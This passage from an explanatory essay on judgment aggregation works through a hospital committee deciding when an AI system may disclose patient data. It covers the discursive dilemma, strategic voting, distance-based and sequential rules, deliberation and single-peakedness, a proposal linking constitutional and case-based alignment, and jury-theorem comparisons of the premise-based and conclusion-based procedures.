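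Their third theorem follows from the other two. For a non-simple problem, any rule that meets universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality can be manipulated.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, illustrate this with a university committee that grants tenure to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. The hospital committee can go wrong in the same way under the premise-based procedure. Member 2 thinks that the hospital can presume consent but that disclosure would prevent no serious harm, and so opposes disclosure. If everyone votes honestly, both conditions pass and the system discloses. But suppose member 2 falsely denies that the hospital can presume consent:

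| | Vote on consent (p) | Vote on harm (q) | Derived verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | |
| Member 2 | No (believes yes) | No | |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | |
| Majority | No | Yes | Do not disclose |

Consent now fails by two votes to one, and the data stay private. Member 3, who also opposes disclosure, could get the same result by falsely denying that disclosure would prevent serious harm.

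An opponent of disclosure can never lose by voting no on both conditions, however the others vote, because a no vote can block disclosure but can never bring it about. Likewise, a supporter can never lose by voting yes on both. If all the members care only about the outcome and vote like this, the premise-based procedure gives the same verdict as a direct vote on disclosure. Dietrich and List prove this for any rule that requires either all of its conditions or at least one of them.

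The official reasons would still differ. If members 2 and 3 both vote no on everything, the committee finds that it cannot presume consent and that disclosure would not prevent serious harm, although two of its three members privately believe the opposite on each point. This undermines Pettit's argument for voting on premises, because the relative would be contesting reasons that most of the committee doesn't accept.

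Under the premise-based procedure, members who care about the group's reasons instead of the outcome gain nothing by misreporting their opinion of a condition, since doing so can't improve the group's result on it. Members might care about reasons because the committee's findings will set precedents. Supporters of deliberative democracy tend to expect people to care about reasons, while economists tend to expect them to care about outcomes. Dietrich and List treat which of these people care about as an empirical question.

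A vote on general principles may be harder to manipulate than a vote on the facts of one case. Someone who helps defeat a principle they believe in, just to block one disclosure, cannot rely on that principle in later cases. A person who cares intensely about one kind of case may still think this is worth it.

Conclusion-based voting gives members no such opportunity, because a member who opposes disclosure cannot do better than to vote against it. But this assumes that members want the group's verdict to match their own judgment. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but does not want a panel to say so, because higher taxes would follow. Similarly, a committee member who works for the hospital might think that disclosure is right but vote against it because they fear a lawsuit.

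Global plurality is open to manipulation too. In the seven-member committee, the two members who deny only consent could pretend to accept it, which would make the group's official answer on harm match their own. The system would then disclose the data against their wishes, so they would do this only if the finding on harm mattered more to them than the decision on disclosure. In a vote on moral theories, supporters of a theory with no chance of winning face the more familiar temptation to back whichever leading theory they dislike less.

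When the answers are numbers, people can pull the average toward their own view by exaggerating. Suppose three people rate the seriousness of a privacy breach at 2, 4 and 6 out of 10. The average is 4, but the third person can raise it to about 5.3 by reporting 10. The median is 4 whether they report 6 or 10. The median is safe from manipulation, but as the GDP example showed, taking medians on connected questions can produce inconsistent answers.

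A rule that fails these tests can still be useful. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) points out that the standard in Dietrich and List's 2007 paper is very demanding. It requires that nobody could gain by lying, whatever their preferences, as long as they prefer group judgments closer to their own. With a narrower measure of closeness, some rules for combining rankings leave nothing to gain by lying when there are three options, but not when there are four or more. Members may also value honesty for its own sake.

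But the danger is real in at least one kind of AI training, where people compare a model's answers and developers use their choices to adjust the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that with existing methods, a single person who misreports their preferences can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily worse.

### When the theorems do not apply

The theorems do not apply to logically unconnected questions, such as the committee's verdicts on the husband and the unmarried partner. A further vote on whether the two cases are alike connects the two verdicts and makes the problem non-simple.

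Connected questions are also harmless if members' opinions have a suitable structure. Suppose that five members can stand in a line, from the most willing to disclose to the least:

| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Member D | Member E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serious harm? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disclose? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

On every question, the members who say yes are all on one side of those who say no, a pattern List calls unidimensional alignment. The majority therefore always agrees with member C, who stands in the middle, and the group's answers are consistent because C's are. The line might run from left to right in politics or from religious to secular, and the yes votes can be at either end, depending on the question.

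No such line exists for the original committee. Member 1 alone favours disclosure and so must stand at one end, with only one neighbour. The votes on consent require that neighbour to be member 2, but the votes on harm require it to be member 3.

Majority voting also works for the hospital if no member accepts both conditions. Consent and harm then cannot both win a majority, because any two majorities share a member.

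Some theorists hope that discussion can lead people to see a problem in the same way, even if they still disagree about the answer. Whether it does is an empirical question, and List and Pettit cite Sunstein's work on how discussion can polarise groups as a reason for doubt.

### What each procedure gives up

A group whose opinions lack such a structure has to give up one of the conditions. It can give up completeness by requiring a large majority. In the hospital's case, if accepting any claim or its negation takes more than two-thirds of the votes, the committee will never contradict itself, because any three majorities of that size share a member. But a committee of three would then have to be unanimous, and the original committee would not settle consent, harm or disclosure. List suggests that this approach suits bodies with a culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, which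 can tolerate some deadlock.

Alternatively, the committee can give up pairwise neutrality and let every member veto a yes. The answer to each question is then yes if everyone votes yes, and otherwise no. The answers are complete, and they always fit the hospital's rule, since everyone favours disclosure exactly when everyone accepts both conditions. Nobody gains by lying, because a member who votes no always gets a no, and a member who wants a yes cannot overcome someone else's veto. This would make sense if wrongly releasing data were much worse than wrongly withholding it, but in a large group almost nothing would pass.

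The veto may fail if the committee also votes on the rule that links consent and harm to disclosure. Dietrich and List prove that, for problems of this kind, any rule that nobody can manipulate and that always gives complete and consistent answers is either a dictatorship or fixes the result on some claim in advance.

Their proof treats the hospital's rule as a claim about the present case alone, namely that disclosure is permissible here exactly when both conditions are met. A committee that finds neither condition met and forbids disclosure must accept the rule, because the case fits it. But a moral rule normally covers other cases too, and someone can agree with its verdict here while rejecting it in general. Dietrich and List note that their result no longer applies if the rule is also a claim about what would be true in other circumstances. The veto can then survive a vote on the rule.

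The table shows what each procedure gives up on a problem like the hospital's. Its last column assumes that members want the group's verdict on disclosure to match their own.

| Procedure | What it gives up | Can a member change the verdict by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Issuewise independence, for the verdict only | Yes, by lying about a premise |
| Conclusion-based | Completeness, since it leaves the premises undecided | No |
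| Theory vote (global plurality) | Issuewise independence, for every question | Yes, by backing another theory |
| Issue-by-issue majority | Collective consistency | No |
| More than two-thirds for every claim | Completeness | No |
| Veto for every member | Pairwise neutrality | No |

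## Settling principles and verdicts together

The premise-based procedure never lets a verdict correct a principle, and the conclusion-based procedure never allows the reverse. Someone reasoning alone about ethics usually allows both. Suppose a doctor believes that the hospital's system may disclose data whenever the hospital can presume the patient's consent and disclosure would prevent serious harm. She then hears of a case that meets both conditions, but it seems wrong to her that the system would send a psychiatric record to the patient's estranged brother. She might add a condition to her principle, or she might decide that she objects only because she dislikes the brother, and keep the principle. At each step she gives up whichever belief she is less sure of. After enough of these adjustments, her principles and verdicts fit together, a state John Rawls called "reflective equilibrium".

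It is harder to say what this method requires of a group. Majority judgments can conflict even if each member reaches their own equilibrium before voting. The members of the original hospital committee may already have done so, since each member's views on consent, harm and disclosure fit together and need no adjustment, yet their majority judgments conflict. The members could instead keep talking until they all reach the same equilibrium, but a group that could count on doing so would not need a voting rule.

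The committee could instead adjust its collective judgments, giving up one of its three majority judgments by denying consent, denying harm or accepting disclosure. Each option overrides two of the three members. The votes do not show which judgment the committee is least sure of, because a hesitant yes counts as much as a confident one. Members could report how confident they are, but anyone who wanted to win could claim to be certain. The committee therefore needs some other way to decide which judgment to give up.

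### Choosing the closest consistent answers

Under a distance-based rule, the group adopts the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with its members' answers. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two sets of answers differ. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) credits Pigozzi with the first such rule for judgments, in 2006, and Miller and Osherson with the version used here, in 2009. The idea came partly from computer scientists who needed to combine databases that contradict one another.

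The hospital's rule allows four possible decisions. The table shows how far each is from the members' views.

| Possible decision | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total | Total if the conclusion counts double | Total if each premise counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions met: disclose | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Only consent: refuse | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Only harm: refuse | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
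| Neither: refuse | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Lower scores are better. With equal weights, the three members' own sets of answers tie at 4 and rejecting everything scores 5, so the committee still does not know whether to disclose. If the conclusion counts double, refusal wins with 5 against 6 for disclosure, although the committee cannot tell which condition to deny. If each premise counts double, disclosure wins with 6 against 7 for refusal.

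More generally, each premise can count once and the conclusion *t* times. If the committee accepts both premises and discloses, members 2 and 3 each disagree on one premise and the conclusion, for a total disagreement of 2 + 2*t*. If it rejects only one premise and refuses, member 1 disagrees on that premise and the conclusion, and one other member disagrees on both premises, for a total of 3 + *t*. Disclosure therefore wins if *t* is below 1, and refusal wins if *t* is above 1.

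Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger prove in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* that this holds for any group with a rule like the hospital's. A weight of zero on the conclusion gives the premise-based procedure, and as the weight grows without limit, the results approach those of the conclusion-based procedure. A committee that adopts a distance-based rule to avoid choosing between the two procedures must still choose a weight, and in a case as evenly balanced as this one, that is in effect the same choice.

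In less balanced cases the rule offers a real compromise because it accounts for the size of each majority. Hartmann and colleagues describe a court of seven judges in which each premise passes by five votes to two and the conclusion fails by four to three. If the premises and the conclusion have equal weight, the court accepts the conclusion, because doing so gives a total distance of 8, compared with 10 for the nearest alternative. The court would reject it only if the conclusion counted more than three times as much as a premise. It seems reasonable for two clear majorities to outweigh a narrow one.

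The rule also helps with the most serious objection to premise-based voting, that it can produce a verdict every member rejects. With equal weights, a group accepts the conclusion only if, for each premise, the votes for that premise plus the votes for the conclusion exceed the number of members. (In the original committee they equal it, which causes the tie.) If nobody supports the conclusion, no premise can meet this test. So the committee that unanimously opposed disclosure would refuse to disclose, even though each of the three conditions passed by two votes to one. It would disclose only if the conclusion had less than a third of the weight of each premise.

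But the weights also depend on which questions are on the list. Suppose someone adds "Are both conditions met?" to the original three. Every member answers it the same way as the disclosure question, so it adds no information, but the conclusion now in effect counts double and the tie becomes a refusal. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) raises the related objection that the Hamming distance treats a question with many logical links to others like a question with none. Theorists have proposed other distances to correct this.

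One alternative, the drastic distance, treats any two different sets of answers as equally far apart. The group then adopts the set that the most members hold. This is the global plurality rule, the closest formal counterpart of a theory vote. Premise-based voting, conclusion-based voting and voting on whole packages can therefore all be described as distance-based rules that measure disagreement differently. This description is useful for comparing them, but it gives a group no reason to prefer one measure to another.

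The rule also does not prevent manipulation, because it does not satisfy issuewise independence. In the original committee, member 2 can break the tie in favour of refusal by falsely denying consent, the same lie that worked under the premise-based procedure.

### Letting earlier votes bind later ones

A group can also take its questions one at a time. In sequential majority voting, it fixes an order and decides each question by majority, unless its earlier answers already imply an answer, which it then accepts even if the majority disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* notes that such rules guarantee consistency but, like distance-based rules, do not satisfy issuewise independence.

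The hospital committee can take its three questions in six different orders. Swapping the first two makes no difference, which leaves three cases:

| Last question | Majority answers to the first two | Answer the committee must then accept |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Consent: yes. Harm: yes | Disclose |
| Harm | Consent: yes. Disclosure: no | No serious harm to prevent |
| Consent | Harm: yes. Disclosure: no | Cannot presume consent |

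The committee follows the majority on the first two questions and overrides it on the last. It discloses only if it decides on disclosure last, in which case the procedure is the same as the premise-based one. If it decides on disclosure earlier, it refuses. Unlike a committee that votes only on the conclusion, it can then give the relative a reason, but two of the three members reject that reason.

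In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List (2002) calls a decision process path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of the questions. Depending on the order, sequential voting can also overturn a unanimous judgment. In one example, a government of three must decide whether to spend more on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. All three members agree that the government can afford two of the increases without higher taxes, but not all three. Each member supports a different two, and nobody wants a tax rise. If the government votes on taxes first, it rejects the rise, approves more spending on education and health care, and must then reject more spending on defence. If it votes on taxes last, it has already approved all three increases and must raise taxes against the wishes of every member.

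Individuals can have the same problem. List imagines someone who is inclined to believe that young people should be free to choose their own path after school, which would rule out compulsory national service, but also that such service reduces youth crime, which would justify it. If this person never revises an earlier conclusion, they can validly reason their way to rejecting national service by considering freedom first, or to supporting it by considering crime first. One person can solve the problem by noticing that the starting beliefs conflict and giving one up, as reflective equilibrium requires. List proves that the order can reverse an answer only if the starting beliefs are inconsistent in this way. But a group's majority judgments can be inconsistent even if every member's beliefs are consistent, so careful thinking by the members does not protect the group. If the group treats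 its members equally, allows them any consistent opinions and answers every question, no method of voting on each question can guarantee that the order will never matter.

This gives power to whoever sets the agenda. A chair can put disclosure last if she wants the data released, or first if she wants it kept private. Fixing the order in advance helps, but members can still misreport their views on early questions to influence later ones. In the government example, when taxes come first and defence last, a member who cares most about defence can vote against health spending she supports so that the government is free to spend more on defence.

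A group sometimes has good reasons to let earlier decisions bind later ones. List mentions precedent, the cost of reversing a decision, the need to keep promises, and cases where some questions are logically prior to others. In ethics, however, people often disagree about which questions are logically prior. According to the Belmont Report, principles justify particular judgments, which suggests voting on principles first. Toulmin thought the commissioners were surer of their particular judgments than of the principles, which suggests voting on cases first.

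List also mentions the reverse policy, in which the group accepts the majority's answer to the newest question and revises its earlier answers to fit. This looks more like reflective equilibrium, because the group can revise a principle in light of a verdict. If the committee has accepted consent and harm and then votes against disclosure, it keeps the refusal and reconsiders the conditions. But the order of the votes still decides the outcome, since the last vote always stands, and the committee has no way to tell which condition to give up.

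Sequential voting also requires someone to work out at each step what the earlier answers imply. Nagai and Ono apply Peleg and Zamir's sequential procedure to claims about what must or may be so. They identify checking consistency as the bottleneck and found an efficient way to do it for the claims they study. Checking whether a new verdict fits a list of principles written in ordinary language is harder, because people may disagree about what the principles imply.

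### Whether discussion gives opinions a common structure

None of these difficulties arises if the majority judgments are already consistent. The order of the votes then does not affect the result. Majority judgments are consistent under unidimensional alignment, which means that the members can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, those who vote yes are all on one side and those who vote no are all on the other.

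List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, explains how a group might come to have this structure. Its members first need to agree on what they are disagreeing about. Suppose the hospital committee sees its disagreement as one between protecting privacy and sharing information, and each member takes a position somewhere between the two extremes. Each question then has its own threshold, with members on one side saying yes and those on the other saying no. If the group also deals with a logically unrelated topic, such as embryo research, its members can line up differently on that topic without causing a contradiction.

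The answers to the hospital's questions may not line up like this. Whether the hospital can presume consent depends on what the patient would have wanted, and whether disclosure would prevent serious harm depends on medical facts. Someone who assesses the two separately might easily accept either one without the other. If members' answers do line up, a general attitude to privacy may be influencing their view of the medical facts. Nehring's test for good premises was that different evidence should bear on each, so there is little reason to expect members' answers to line up on premises that pass it.

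*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on whether discussion creates a common structure. It uses nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend in small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and then answers the same questions again. The polls covered thirteen issues, including electricity policy in Texas, the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic.

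These participants ranked options instead of answering linked yes-or-no questions, so the study measured a related property called single-peakedness. A group's rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite in either direction. For example, people might place coal, natural gas and wind on a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. Those who favour wind would then rank gas second and coal last, and nobody would rank gas last. If everyone's rankings fit one such line, majorities cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Large groups rarely fit a line perfectly, so List and colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings fitted the same line.

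Across the thirteen issues, that share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The change depended on how much public attention the issue had already received:

| Prior public attention | Number of issues | Average change in the share who fit one line |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +14 points |
| Moderate | 3 | +12 points |
| High | 3 | −1 point |

Greater agreement about which option was best does not explain the rise, since by the study's measure such agreement fell slightly on average and increased on only four issues. But learning seems to have mattered. The share rose by 15 points among participants who did better on factual questions at the end, and by 5 points among the rest. Even on the three prominent issues, it rose by 8 points among the better informed, but fell by 11 among the others.

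Most of the polls did not separate the effect of the discussion from other influences between the two questionnaires. In New Haven, though, half the participants discussed the local airport first and the other half sharing tax revenue. The results suggested that the discussion produced most of the change.

These findings are more encouraging for groups that take up unfamiliar questions, such as citizens choosing rules for a hospital's AI system, than for groups debating abortion or assisted dying, on which most people have heard the arguments many times. The three prominent issues had less room for improvement because their average share was already 75 per cent before the discussion, but debate on a moral question may not have brought people that close to a common line. People who hold different moral theories often disagree about what is at stake. A utilitarian may see disclosure as a matter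 of benefits and harms, while someone who believes in a right to privacy asks who has the authority to release the data. To agree on one line for all the options, at least one of them would probably have to give up part of their theory.

Discussion may even make the problem worse. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members rationally revised their preferences in response to one another. When members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. These people were simulated, but strong attachment to one's own opinion is common in ethics, and some regard it as a virtue.

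### Choosing principles and fixing their meaning through cases

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Nicholas Caputo proposes a different way to combine principles and cases in AI models. Caputo compares an AI model with a judge, since both have to apply general language to situations its authors did not foresee, and both draw on a record of earlier examples. Caputo then pairs two methods of guiding a model's behaviour with two theories of how judges should decide.

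The first pair matches training a model on a written constitution with Ronald Dworkin's theory of law. In Dworkin's theory, a judge first looks for interpretations of the law that fit past decisions, then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Similarly, the model learns patterns from a mass of text, and its developers then use general principles to select among its possible answers. Caputo sees two weaknesses in this method. Principles such as "be fair" leave most of their interpretation to the model, and if a majority chooses the principles, they may not protect minorities. Caputo therefore recommends adding higher-order principles for resolving conflicts among the others. In an example from Dworkin, political decisions should mainly follow majority opinion, but less so, or not at all, when serious constitutional rights are at stake.

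The second pair is case-based reasoning and Sunstein, whose defence of agreement on particular cases helped inspire the technique. Researchers start with a few cases, and experts choose a feature that might matter, such as the age of a person using an internet service. A language model then writes versions of each case that vary this feature, and people say what should happen in each. If their answers change when the user becomes an adult, a model trained on the results can learn that adulthood matters, even if people haven't agreed on why. The weakness is that any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, so someone has to choose which features to test. Experts currently make that choice, and the public never considers the features they leave out.

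Caputo suggests using each method to correct the other's weaknesses. People would first choose principles on a platform like the one Anthropic used for Collective Constitutional AI. A language model would then write cases that test those principles, and the same people would decide each case and explain their answers. Their decisions would serve as fixed points for interpreting the principles. If a case involved several principles, people who had chosen different ones would all consider it. When they reached the same answer, they would have agreed on a result without agreeing on a theory, and the model could rely on that result in later cases.

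Unlike a list of principles alone, settling principles and verdicts together would let people see some of a principle's consequences before a model began to apply it. Their verdicts would also give the model guidance that a phrase like "respect privacy" does not. The written cases could also stipulate the facts. If a case states that disclosure would prevent serious harm, people cannot disagree about whether it would, which removes one source of the discursive dilemma.

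Participants can still disagree about the principles, which may make the fixed points hard to interpret. Suppose three people divide over a case with stipulated facts as the hospital committee did. Most think these facts are enough to presume consent, and most think the harm is serious enough, yet most would refuse disclosure. If the refusal becomes a fixed point, a model could learn from it either a stricter standard for consent or a stricter standard for harm. A majority rejects each of these stricter standards, and the two lead to different verdicts in later cases. The participants' written explanations would reveal the disagreement but not settle it.

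The proposal therefore needs a rule for when a majority's decision on a case conflicts with a principle a majority has chosen. If the decision always prevails, the group is in effect voting on verdicts, and the principles mainly determine which cases it considers. If the principle always prevails, the cases can clarify it but never correct it. Any policy in between requires something like the weights or the order of voting discussed above.

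Nobody has yet tested the combination. Caputo expects it to be fairly easy to build, because the existing platform would need only modest changes, but says experiments are needed to find out whether it would improve a model's behaviour. Such experiments could also measure how often people's decisions on cases conflict with the principles they have just chosen, and whether they then prefer to change the decision or the principle.

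## How often the procedures disagree and which is then right

The hospital committee's members split in a way that makes the procedures disagree. If real groups rarely split like this, the choice of procedure will seldom matter. List (2005), in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, calculated how likely such a split is. In List's model, each member accepts both conditions, only consent, only harm, or neither. Each of these four views has a probability that is the same for every member, and members form their views independently. The discursive dilemma occurs when consent and harm each win a majority but fewer than half the members accept both.

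The table shows the probability of the dilemma for some of the chances that List tried.

| Accepts both | Only consent | Only harm | Neither | 3 members | 31 members | 101 members | 1,501 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 29% | 34% | 61% |
| 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 52% | 58% | 78% |
| 51% | 20% | 20% | 9% | 12% | 44% | 42% | 22% |
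| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 22% | 91% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

In the top row, the votes on consent and harm are like two separate coin tosses, so both conditions pass about a quarter of the time. In a large group, only about a quarter of the members accept both, so a direct vote on disclosure almost always fails. The dilemma therefore occurs nearly every time both conditions pass.

Small changes in how likely members are to hold each view make a large difference to how often the dilemma occurs. If each member is more likely than not to accept consent, and more likely than not to accept harm, but less likely than not to accept both, the probability of the dilemma approaches one as the group grows. If members are less likely than not to accept either one of the conditions, or more likely than not to accept both together, the probability approaches zero. This follows from the law of large numbers.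 In a large group, the share of members who hold a view is close to the chance that any one member holds it, so a view that each member is only slightly more likely than not to hold will almost certainly have a majority.

Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, extended these results to any number of premises, any rule linking them to a conclusion, and any voting threshold. In their model, members can have different leanings, which an adversary may choose from a fixed range to make the dilemma as likely as possible, but each member's vote still depends partly on chance, independently of the others. If every combination of views has some chance of occurring and the conclusion depends on more than one premise, the worst-case probability of the dilemma is zero, falls exponentially as the group grows, or stays above some fixed level however large the group becomes.

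Evidence on how often real groups face the dilemma is scarce. Liu and Xia note that courts and similar bodies decide few cases and keep much of the detail private. List points out that many procedures used in practice, including the premise-based and conclusion-based ones, do not reveal the dilemma even when members' views would produce it. The closest thing to field data that List cites is Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker's study of a 1990 California referendum. Voters passed two of three related environmental propositions and rejected the third, but fewer than 6 per cent of the sampled voters had supported that combination. This shows that majorities on separate questions can overlap very little. Most voters would presumably have opposed a further decision that required exactly that combination, but no such decision was on the ballot.

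### Three members who are each right 60 per cent of the time

Judging which procedure is right when they disagree requires assuming that the questions have right answers. Condorcet's jury theorem also rests on this assumption. It states that if each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and voters err independently, then the majority in a group of three or more is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) uses the theorem to compare the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures.

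Suppose each of three members has a 0.6 chance of being right about consent and, independently, a 0.6 chance of being right about harm. All three are right about consent with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about consent with probability 0.648. The same is true for harm.

If both conditions hold, the system should disclose. Under the premise-based procedure, the committee reaches this conclusion when it is right about both conditions, which has a probability of 0.648², or 42 per cent. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a member votes for disclosure only if they accept both conditions, which has a probability of 0.6², or 0.36. The probability that at least two members do so is 3 × 0.36² × 0.64 + 0.36³, or about 30 per cent.

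If the hospital can presume consent but disclosure would prevent no serious harm, the system should refuse. The premise-based procedure gives the wrong answer only if the majority is right about consent and wrong about harm. This happens with probability 0.648 × 0.352, or 23 per cent, so the committee is right 77 per cent of the time. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each member wrongly votes for disclosure with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A majority does so about 15 per cent of the time, so the committee is right about 85 per cent of the time.

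| Conditions that hold | Right answer | Premise-based procedure is right | Conclusion-based procedure is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Disclose | 42% | 30% |
| Only one | Refuse | 77% | 85% |
| Neither | Refuse | 88% | 93% |

The conclusion-based procedure does better whenever refusal is correct, because it leads to refusal more often. With three members, the procedures disagree only when one member accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second, which is how the original hospital committee divided. The gap between the two columns is the probability of that pattern.

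The same assumptions suggest what the original committee should do. Suppose that, before anyone votes, each condition is as likely to hold as not. Two members accept consent and one rejects it. Since the members are equally reliable, one yes and the no cancel out. That leaves one yes from someone who is right 60 per cent of the time, so consent holds with probability 0.6. The same is true of harm. The probability that both conditions hold is therefore 0.36, and the committee should probably refuse, which is the result of the conclusion-based procedure. But if each member were right 80 per cent of the time, the probability would be 0.64, and the committee should probably disclose.

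The recommendation changes when a member's competence (the chance of being right about one condition) is about 0.71, the value whose square is one half.

### Why larger groups make the difference greater

The same number is the threshold for large groups when both conditions hold. A member with competence *p* accepts both conditions with probability *p*². If *p* is between 0.5 and 0.71, most members are right about consent and most are right about harm, but fewer than half are right about both. Adding members then makes each premise vote more reliable, but it also makes a direct vote on disclosure almost certain to be wrong and the dilemma almost certain to occur. If *p* is above 0.71, more than half the members are likely to accept both conditions, and both procedures become almost certain to be right as the group grows.

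Consider a group of 101 members who each judge any given condition correctly 60 per cent of the time. If every condition holds, the premise-based procedure correctly leads to disclosure about 96 per cent of the time, and the conclusion-based procedure does so less than 1 per cent of the time. If at least one condition fails, both procedures almost always correctly lead to refusal, because a majority will probably notice the failure.

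The threshold rises with the number of conditions. With *k* conditions, members must be right about each with a probability above the *k*th root of one half, which is about 0.79 for three conditions and 0.93 for ten. In the earlier example of ten conditions, premise-based voting led to a verdict that almost everyone rejected. Under the jury theorem's assumptions, this is the expected result when all ten conditions hold and each person is right about each condition 60 per cent of the time. The majorities on the premises are then right, and so is the verdict that almost everyone rejected.

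Overall accuracy also depends on how often the conditions hold. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the premise-based procedure is generally better, but that the conclusion-based procedure tends to do better when groups are small, members are less competent, or the conditions are less likely to hold. If each condition has an even chance of holding, a three-member committee with competence 0.6 is right about 71 per cent of the time under the premise-based procedure and 73 per cent under the conclusion-based one. The premise-based procedure becomes more accurate once each condition has more than about a 62 per cent chance of holding. With 101 members and even chances, the premise-based procedure is right about 98 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based one about 75 per cent.

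If either condition alone is enough for disclosure, the results reverse. The dilemma becomes almost certain in large groups when both conditions fail and competence is between 0.5 and 0.71. Most members then wrongly think at least one condition holds, so a direct vote leads to disclosure, while separate votes on each condition lead to refusal.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A committee can reach the right decision for the wrong reasons. Suppose the hospital can presume consent, but disclosure would not prevent serious harm. If the committee gets both questions wrong, it still refuses the request, because it believes the hospital cannot presume consent. The refusal is correct, but the committee gives the relative a false explanation, and if it treats its finding on consent as a precedent, it may wrongly refuse a later request.

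Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore calculate separately how often each procedure leads to the right answer for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure does so when a majority is right about consent and a majority, not necessarily the same one, is right about harm. The conclusion-based procedure requires the same majority to be right about both, so it can never do better on this measure. In the three-member example, the premise-based procedure gives the right answer for the right reasons 42 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 30 per cent, whichever conditions hold. When only one condition holds, the conclusion-based procedure leads to the right answer 85 per cent of the time, but in most of those cases no majority has reasoned correctly about both conditions.

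How much it matters that a committee reached the right answer from mistaken findings depends on what the group wants from its decision. Pettit's argument for premise-based voting depends on the group giving reasons that other people can contest, and a committee that is right by luck has given the relative the wrong reasons to contest. But a patient whose record stays private because of such a mistake is still better off than one whose record the system wrongly releases. If the committee will never rely on its findings again, it can reasonably care only about the answer.

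### When one kind of mistake is worse

Wrongly releasing a psychiatric record may do more damage than wrongly withholding it. Two 2021 papers in *Social Choice and Welfare* help show when such a difference should change the procedure.

*Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* (Miyashita, 2021) proved that if every condition is necessary for a yes, the premise-based procedure gives a yes whenever the conclusion-based procedure does. If any one condition is enough for a yes, the premise-based procedure gives a no whenever the other does. With simple majority voting, these are the only kinds of rule under which one procedure is always at least as cautious as the other. If a rule requires two conditions out of four, for example, neither procedure is always the more cautious one.

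Alabert and Farré (2021), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compared the procedures by their rates of wrong yeses and wrong noes. Like Bovens and Rabinowicz, they assume that all members are equally competent and err independently. They measure wrong yeses in the case where exactly one condition holds, since a wrong yes is most likely then. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the premise-based procedure is better for any odd number of members from three up and any competence above one half.

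This result differs from the figures of 71 and 73 per cent above, which favoured the conclusion-based procedure, because the errors are weighted differently. When each condition has an even chance of holding, both hold only a quarter of the time, so the committee has fewer opportunities to refuse wrongly than to disclose wrongly. Alabert and Farré weight the two error rates equally, however often each situation arises. A hospital that receives mostly unjustified requests should therefore adjust the weights before relying on their result.

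The conclusion-based procedure can be better if a wrong yes, such as a wrongful disclosure, is worse than a wrong no, such as a wrongful refusal. For a three-member committee, it is better when the share of the total weight given to wrong yeses exceeds the members' competence. At a competence of 0.6, a wrongful disclosure must be more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and at 0.8, more than four times as bad. Larger committees require a greater difference.

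Alabert and Farré also propose an intermediate procedure. The committee discloses only if the members who accept both conditions outnumber those who reject consent and also those who reject harm. In committees of three or five, this gives the same results as the conclusion-based procedure. In a committee of seven, suppose three members accept both conditions, two accept only consent and two accept only harm. The three outnumber the two who reject each condition, so the committee discloses, although it would refuse under the conclusion-based procedure. If instead two members accept both, two accept only consent, two accept only harm and one accepts neither, both conditions pass by four votes to three, but the intermediate procedure leads to refusal. It may suit a hospital that worries somewhat more about wrongful disclosure but does not want narrow disagreements to block every release.

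### Members who vote strategically for the right answer

These comparisons assume that everyone votes honestly. As described earlier, members who want different outcomes can gain by misreporting their views, but members who all want the right answer can also have a reason to misreport. A member's vote changes the result only when the others are closely divided, and that division is evidence about the case. *Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2015) studies groups whose members share the same standard for a correct decision and vote strategically to meet it.

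In such groups, the premise-based procedure is never worse than a direct vote on disclosure if members coordinate on the best way to use it. They can copy any way of voting directly by accepting both conditions whenever they would have voted for disclosure and rejecting both whenever they would have voted against it. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that if nobody could gain by changing strategy in the direct vote, nobody can gain by doing so in the copied version either. Members can also vote on the premises in ways that a direct vote does not allow, and some of these are better.

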